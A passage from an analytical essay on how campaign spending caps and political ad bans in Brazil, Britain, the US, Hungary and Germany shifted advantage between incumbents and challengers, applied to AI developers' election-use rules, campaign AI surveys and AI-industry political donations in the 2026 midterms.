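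Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, compared towns on either side of this line. They estimated that the stricter cap brought in 9% more candidates, who were on average 40% less wealthy, and cut re-election rates by 11 percentage points. In the published version (2022), they again found that stricter limits attracted more candidates and made re-election less likely, but found no significant short-run improvement in policy areas such as education and health.

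Incumbents lost more because they had been spending more. They could raise money more easily, so a cap was more likely to limit their spending. The researchers estimated that 1% more spending increased a challenger's vote share by 0.74% and an incumbent's by 0.64%. New candidates also took votes from incumbents. In the researchers' simulation, halving a R$100,000 cap lowered the average incumbent's vote share by 6 points, but by only 3 points if nobody new could enter the race, as in a two-party system. A similar cap might therefore do less for challengers in the United States.

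British evidence is consistent with the Brazilian finding. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (Fouirnaies, 2021) found that higher limits were associated with fewer candidates and a larger advantage for sitting members of Parliament. But a study of American state high court races from 1990 to 2004, *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections* (2011), supports the standard argument. It concluded that restrictions hurt challengers because additional spending helped them more than it helped incumbents.

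In both the Brazilian and American studies, an extra dollar helps a challenger more than an incumbent, but the studies cover different kinds of limits. Brazil's cap on a candidate's total spending mostly affected the biggest spenders, whereas the contribution limits in the American study can make it harder for an unknown candidate to raise enough money.

Unlike a spending cap, an ad ban can hurt challengers more than incumbents. Suppose an incumbent has $1 million, including $100,000 for Facebook ads, and a challenger has $20,000, including $15,000 for Facebook ads. A spending cap of $500,000 would halve the incumbent's budget and leave the challenger's unchanged. A ban on Facebook ads would disrupt 10% of the incumbent's budget and 75% of the challenger's. The incumbent could move the money to television, but $15,000 wouldn't buy the challenger much airtime. So the success of Brazil's cap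 is no reason to expect that banning one cheap tool would help challengers.

### The incumbent who bought most of the ads

In Hungary, the government's side spent €9.2 million on Google and Meta political ads in the first nine months of 2025, or 87% of the total, according to Political Capital. All other advertisers together spent about €1.4 million. A ban that stopped every ad would have cut more than six times as much spending from the government's side as from everyone else combined.

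The opposition could also reach more people without paying for ads. Candidates from Péter Magyar's TISZA party had fewer followers than Fidesz politicians, but their posts drew twice as many reactions. Fidesz made up only part of the difference through supporter groups and extra posts.

TISZA won the election in April 2026, and Fidesz received 36% of the vote after 16 years in power under Viktor Orbán. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that journalists at the fact-checking site Lakmusz argued that the ban had a positive effect overall because it severely disrupted Fidesz's propaganda.

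Despite the timing, the evidence that the ban caused Orbán's defeat is weak. Several independent polls already had TISZA ahead in the summer of 2025, when Fidesz could still buy as many ads as it liked. If those ads were powerful enough for their loss to decide the election, they should have done more to stop TISZA's rise. Political Capital suggested that Fidesz's 36% showed that its campaign had a significant impact, but that is weak evidence too, since nobody knows how Fidesz would have done with a different campaign.

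The Lakmusz journalists' judgment was about how much propaganda people saw, so it doesn't depend on who won. Monitoring in Hungary supports the view that paid political ads fell sharply. A ban can reduce propaganda from a dominant party without changing many votes.

### Did the German ban help the AfD?

In Germany, the far-right AfD had bought few ads. Political advertisers spent about €14 million in the three months before the February 2025 federal election, and the AfD accounted for 2.75% of that, a little under €400,000. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the center-right CDU and center-left SPD each spent about five times as much. Who Targets Me published these figures in September 2026, after a state election in Saxony-Anhalt. It argued that the ban had hurt parties in the center, while the AfD could still use what it used best, emotionally charged posts that platforms'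 algorithms promote for free.

The group acknowledged that advertising hadn't decided the election but thought its disappearance had "probably helped shape the result". The spending figures show which parties lost more advertising, but not how many votes this changed, and the AfD had been growing long before the ban. It doubled its share of the national vote in February 2025, when its rivals could still outspend it online. Anyone measuring the ban's effect would need to separate it from whatever was already making the party popular.

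Dachwitz (2026) was more optimistic about the campaigns themselves in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, a report by the digital rights site netzpolitik.org. Dachwitz spoke to campaigners in three state elections and found that parties had moved money to events, posters, cinemas and regional newspapers. Saxony-Anhalt had 40,000 more posters than in the previous election, and only part of the increase came from new parties. The Greens in Berlin printed stickers that didn't look like party material. In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the new party BSW handed out business cards with QR codes that led to its social media pages.

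Posters have a democratic advantage over targeted ads because people who dislike a party still have to walk past them. They are less useful for reaching a particular group, and many campaigners missed being able to advertise within a single constituency. Dachwitz did not approach the AfD, so the article can't establish how the ban affected that party. But Dachwitz found that social media algorithms had become more important and that they reward populism, which fits Who Targets Me's argument. Campaigns may have become more varied and the AfD may have gained an advantage at the same time.

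### Reliance and replacement

The cases differ in whom the ban helped, but one calculation fits all of them. Let *s* be the share of a campaign's contact with voters that comes from the banned tool, and *r* the share of that contact that the campaign can replace by other means. Then:

loss = s(1 − r)

For example, a challenger might rely on Facebook ads for 60% of her contact with voters and be able to replace a fifth of that if the ads were banned. She would lose 48% of her total contact. If her opponent relies on the ads for 20% of his contact and can replace three quarters of that, he would lose 5%. The ban would help him whether or not he is the incumbent. A ban most helps the candidate who relied least on the banned tool and can replace the largest share of the contact it provided. If one candidate relied on it less but the other can replace a larger share, either could come out ahead.

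| Case | Who relied more on the ads | Who had the better substitute | Whom the ban probably helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small US races, 2020 | Poorly funded campaigns | Well-funded campaigns | Well-funded campaigns, often incumbents |
| Georgia runoffs, 2020–21 | Democrats | Possibly Republicans, through unpaid posts | Possibly Republicans, though both Democrats won |
| Hungary, 2026 | Fidesz | TISZA | TISZA |
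| Eastern Germany, 2026 | The Greens, CDU and SPD | The AfD online, perhaps not offline | Possibly the AfD |

In both European cases, the party that may have benefited was outside government, contrary to the standard argument that bans help incumbents. People may welcome the effect in Hungary and regret it in Germany, but the mechanism is the same, so a company will learn very little about a ban by judging it on whether it likes the party that benefited.

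The formula measures contact with voters but not the effect on their votes. Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect when they removed political ads from people's feeds in the 2020 presidential race, so a well-known candidate may lose a lot of contact and almost no votes. The loss of contact probably matters more to a candidate like Wally White, whom few voters have heard of, though the experiment didn't test such races.

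### Small campaigns and AI

No study appears to have measured how an AI developer's election rules affect incumbents and challengers. The best available answer is an inference from ad bans and from what campaigns say about their use of AI.

A model can do work that a small campaign has no staff to do. A town council candidate with $3,000 probably won't pay a copywriter $50 an hour for 40 hours, which would take two thirds of her budget, but she can afford a $20-a-month chatbot subscription for four months. A Senate campaign already has writers and can turn to a vendor or an open-weight model, so a complete ban on using a developer's model for campaign writing would probably hurt the council candidate more.

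But AI without limits could favor large campaigns too. A Senate campaign with a voter file, an analyst and a texting budget can use 10,000 versions of a message. The council candidate may need 20 messages, and she can't afford to send many more. If she uses the model only for a few drafts, a limit on bulk messages hardly affects her.

A limit on volume could then work somewhat like Brazil's spending cap. A developer might let any campaign generate 200 messages a month without approval, which would be plenty for the council candidate but very restrictive for the Senate campaign. OpenAI's rule on scaled campaign messaging is somewhat similar, but it doesn't say how many messages count as scaled, so the council candidate can't be sure she may use ChatGPT for even one email to her supporters. A cap would also have to count the messages a campaign's vendors generate for it, or the Senate campaign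 could get around the cap by hiring vendors.

Surveys provide more information about professionals than about small campaigns. Greenwood (2026), in *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, reported on 68 campaign professionals, split roughly equally between the parties. 87% used AI at least several times a week. They used it mostly for internal work, such as research and monitoring the news, but 59% used it to draft copy and 53% to make ads. Only 23% used it to target voters.

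The respondents work on campaigns for a living and chose to answer an online survey, so a school board candidate whose sister runs the campaign would probably not be among them. The results make it likely that well-staffed campaigns use AI heavily, but they can't show whether smaller campaigns depend on it more.

The survey also found that 82% of Democrats used Claude most, while 74% of Republicans said they used ChatGPT most. About 45% of Republicans used Grok, compared with 4% of Democrats. The survey included only about 34 people from each party, so the exact figures are unreliable, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. If they are typical of the industry, OpenAI's rules inconvenience more Republicans, and a similar rule from Anthropic would inconvenience more Democrats. Republican advertisers also appear to use more AI in their ads, so a strict rule on realistic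 images might affect them more, whichever developer adopted it.

The harm to either party would usually be small, because a consultant can switch models in an afternoon. The appearance of bias may be a bigger problem. A developer that stops a few hundred campaigns, most of them from one party, will have trouble convincing that party it wasn't the target. OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce this problem by adopting the same basic rules, though their current policies differ widely.

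Weak enforcement also favors candidates who ignore the rules, as it did under the EU ad bans. One Democratic strategist told Brennen and Perault that Democrats tended to follow the platforms' rules in 2020 while Republicans were more willing to ignore them. The strategist was describing the opposing party, and no Republican they interviewed confirmed the claim. But weak enforcement can disadvantage a candidate of either party who follows the rules. If a challenger stops sending AI-written texts because OpenAI forbids them, and the incumbent's vendor keeps sending them, the rule restricts only the challenger.

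A developer can check for these effects by matching its business customers to public lists of candidates, then comparing how often it refuses or suspends incumbents and challengers, large and small campaigns, and each party. It might refuse challengers more often only because they ask for more prohibited work, so reviewers would also need to compare similar requests. Outsiders could help by sending identical prompts from accounts set up as different kinds of campaign.

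Brennen and Perault recommended that ad platforms assess the effect on parties and campaigns before making a major change and publish a review 6 to 12 months afterwards. They also wanted platforms to announce changes at least six months before an election, except in emergencies. By that standard, AI developers would have had to announce rules for the 2026 midterms by early May. OpenAI introduced its rule on images of election interference two weeks before the vote. A late rule against misleading pictures of ballots would do little harm to an honest campaign, but a sudden change to the rules on fundraising emails could leave a small campaign with no time to find another tool.

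### AI money in the midterms

The developers have their own interest in who wins. Congress and state legislatures are deciding how to regulate AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were valued at close to $1 trillion in 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The center, a US group that supports stricter campaign finance laws, reported in late September that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million ahead of the midterms to industry-affiliated political groups, including super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors.

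The center named OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors. But OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It said its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had supported, in a personal capacity, Leading the Future, a political group active on AI policy, and that the company doesn't direct the group or have visibility into its operations.

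The two accounts conflict. The Campaign Legal Center may have counted OpenAI together with its executives, or the company may have given money after June. OpenAI's statement also doesn't specifically mention nonprofits that keep their donors secret. Whatever the explanation, the difference between the company's money and its president's may not reassure a candidate whom Leading the Future opposes, because Brockman still helps run the company that decides whether her campaign can use ChatGPT.

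Suppose this candidate supports strict AI regulation, and OpenAI suspends her campaign's account ten days before the election for sending bulk messages. Her staff may have broken the rule. But OpenAI doesn't publish how often it suspends campaigns of different parties or positions, so neither she nor a journalist could tell whether her opponent would have been treated the same way. There is no public evidence that any developer has enforced its election rules to help candidates it prefers, but without such data there is also little evidence that none has.

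Even a ban that is enforced fairly could serve a developer's political interests. It would barely affect a super PAC with $50 million, which can pay agencies to write its messages, but a candidate running against the industry with $50,000 may depend on a chatbot. This could happen even if the people who write the policy don't intend it.

The problem is more open in Elon Musk's case. Who Targets Me noted that Musk and Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's leading candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, thanked each other after the election. Musk's company, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy as of June 2026. A written rule can't remove an owner's preferences, but outsiders can compare the company's decisions with it.

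A developer could keep the staff who handle its lobbying and political donations away from decisions about individual campaigns, and let someone outside the company hear urgent appeals. It could also include AI regulation in its tests for political bias. Those tests usually check whether a model favors the left or the right, but a model could treat both parties equally and still favor candidates who want fewer rules for its developer.
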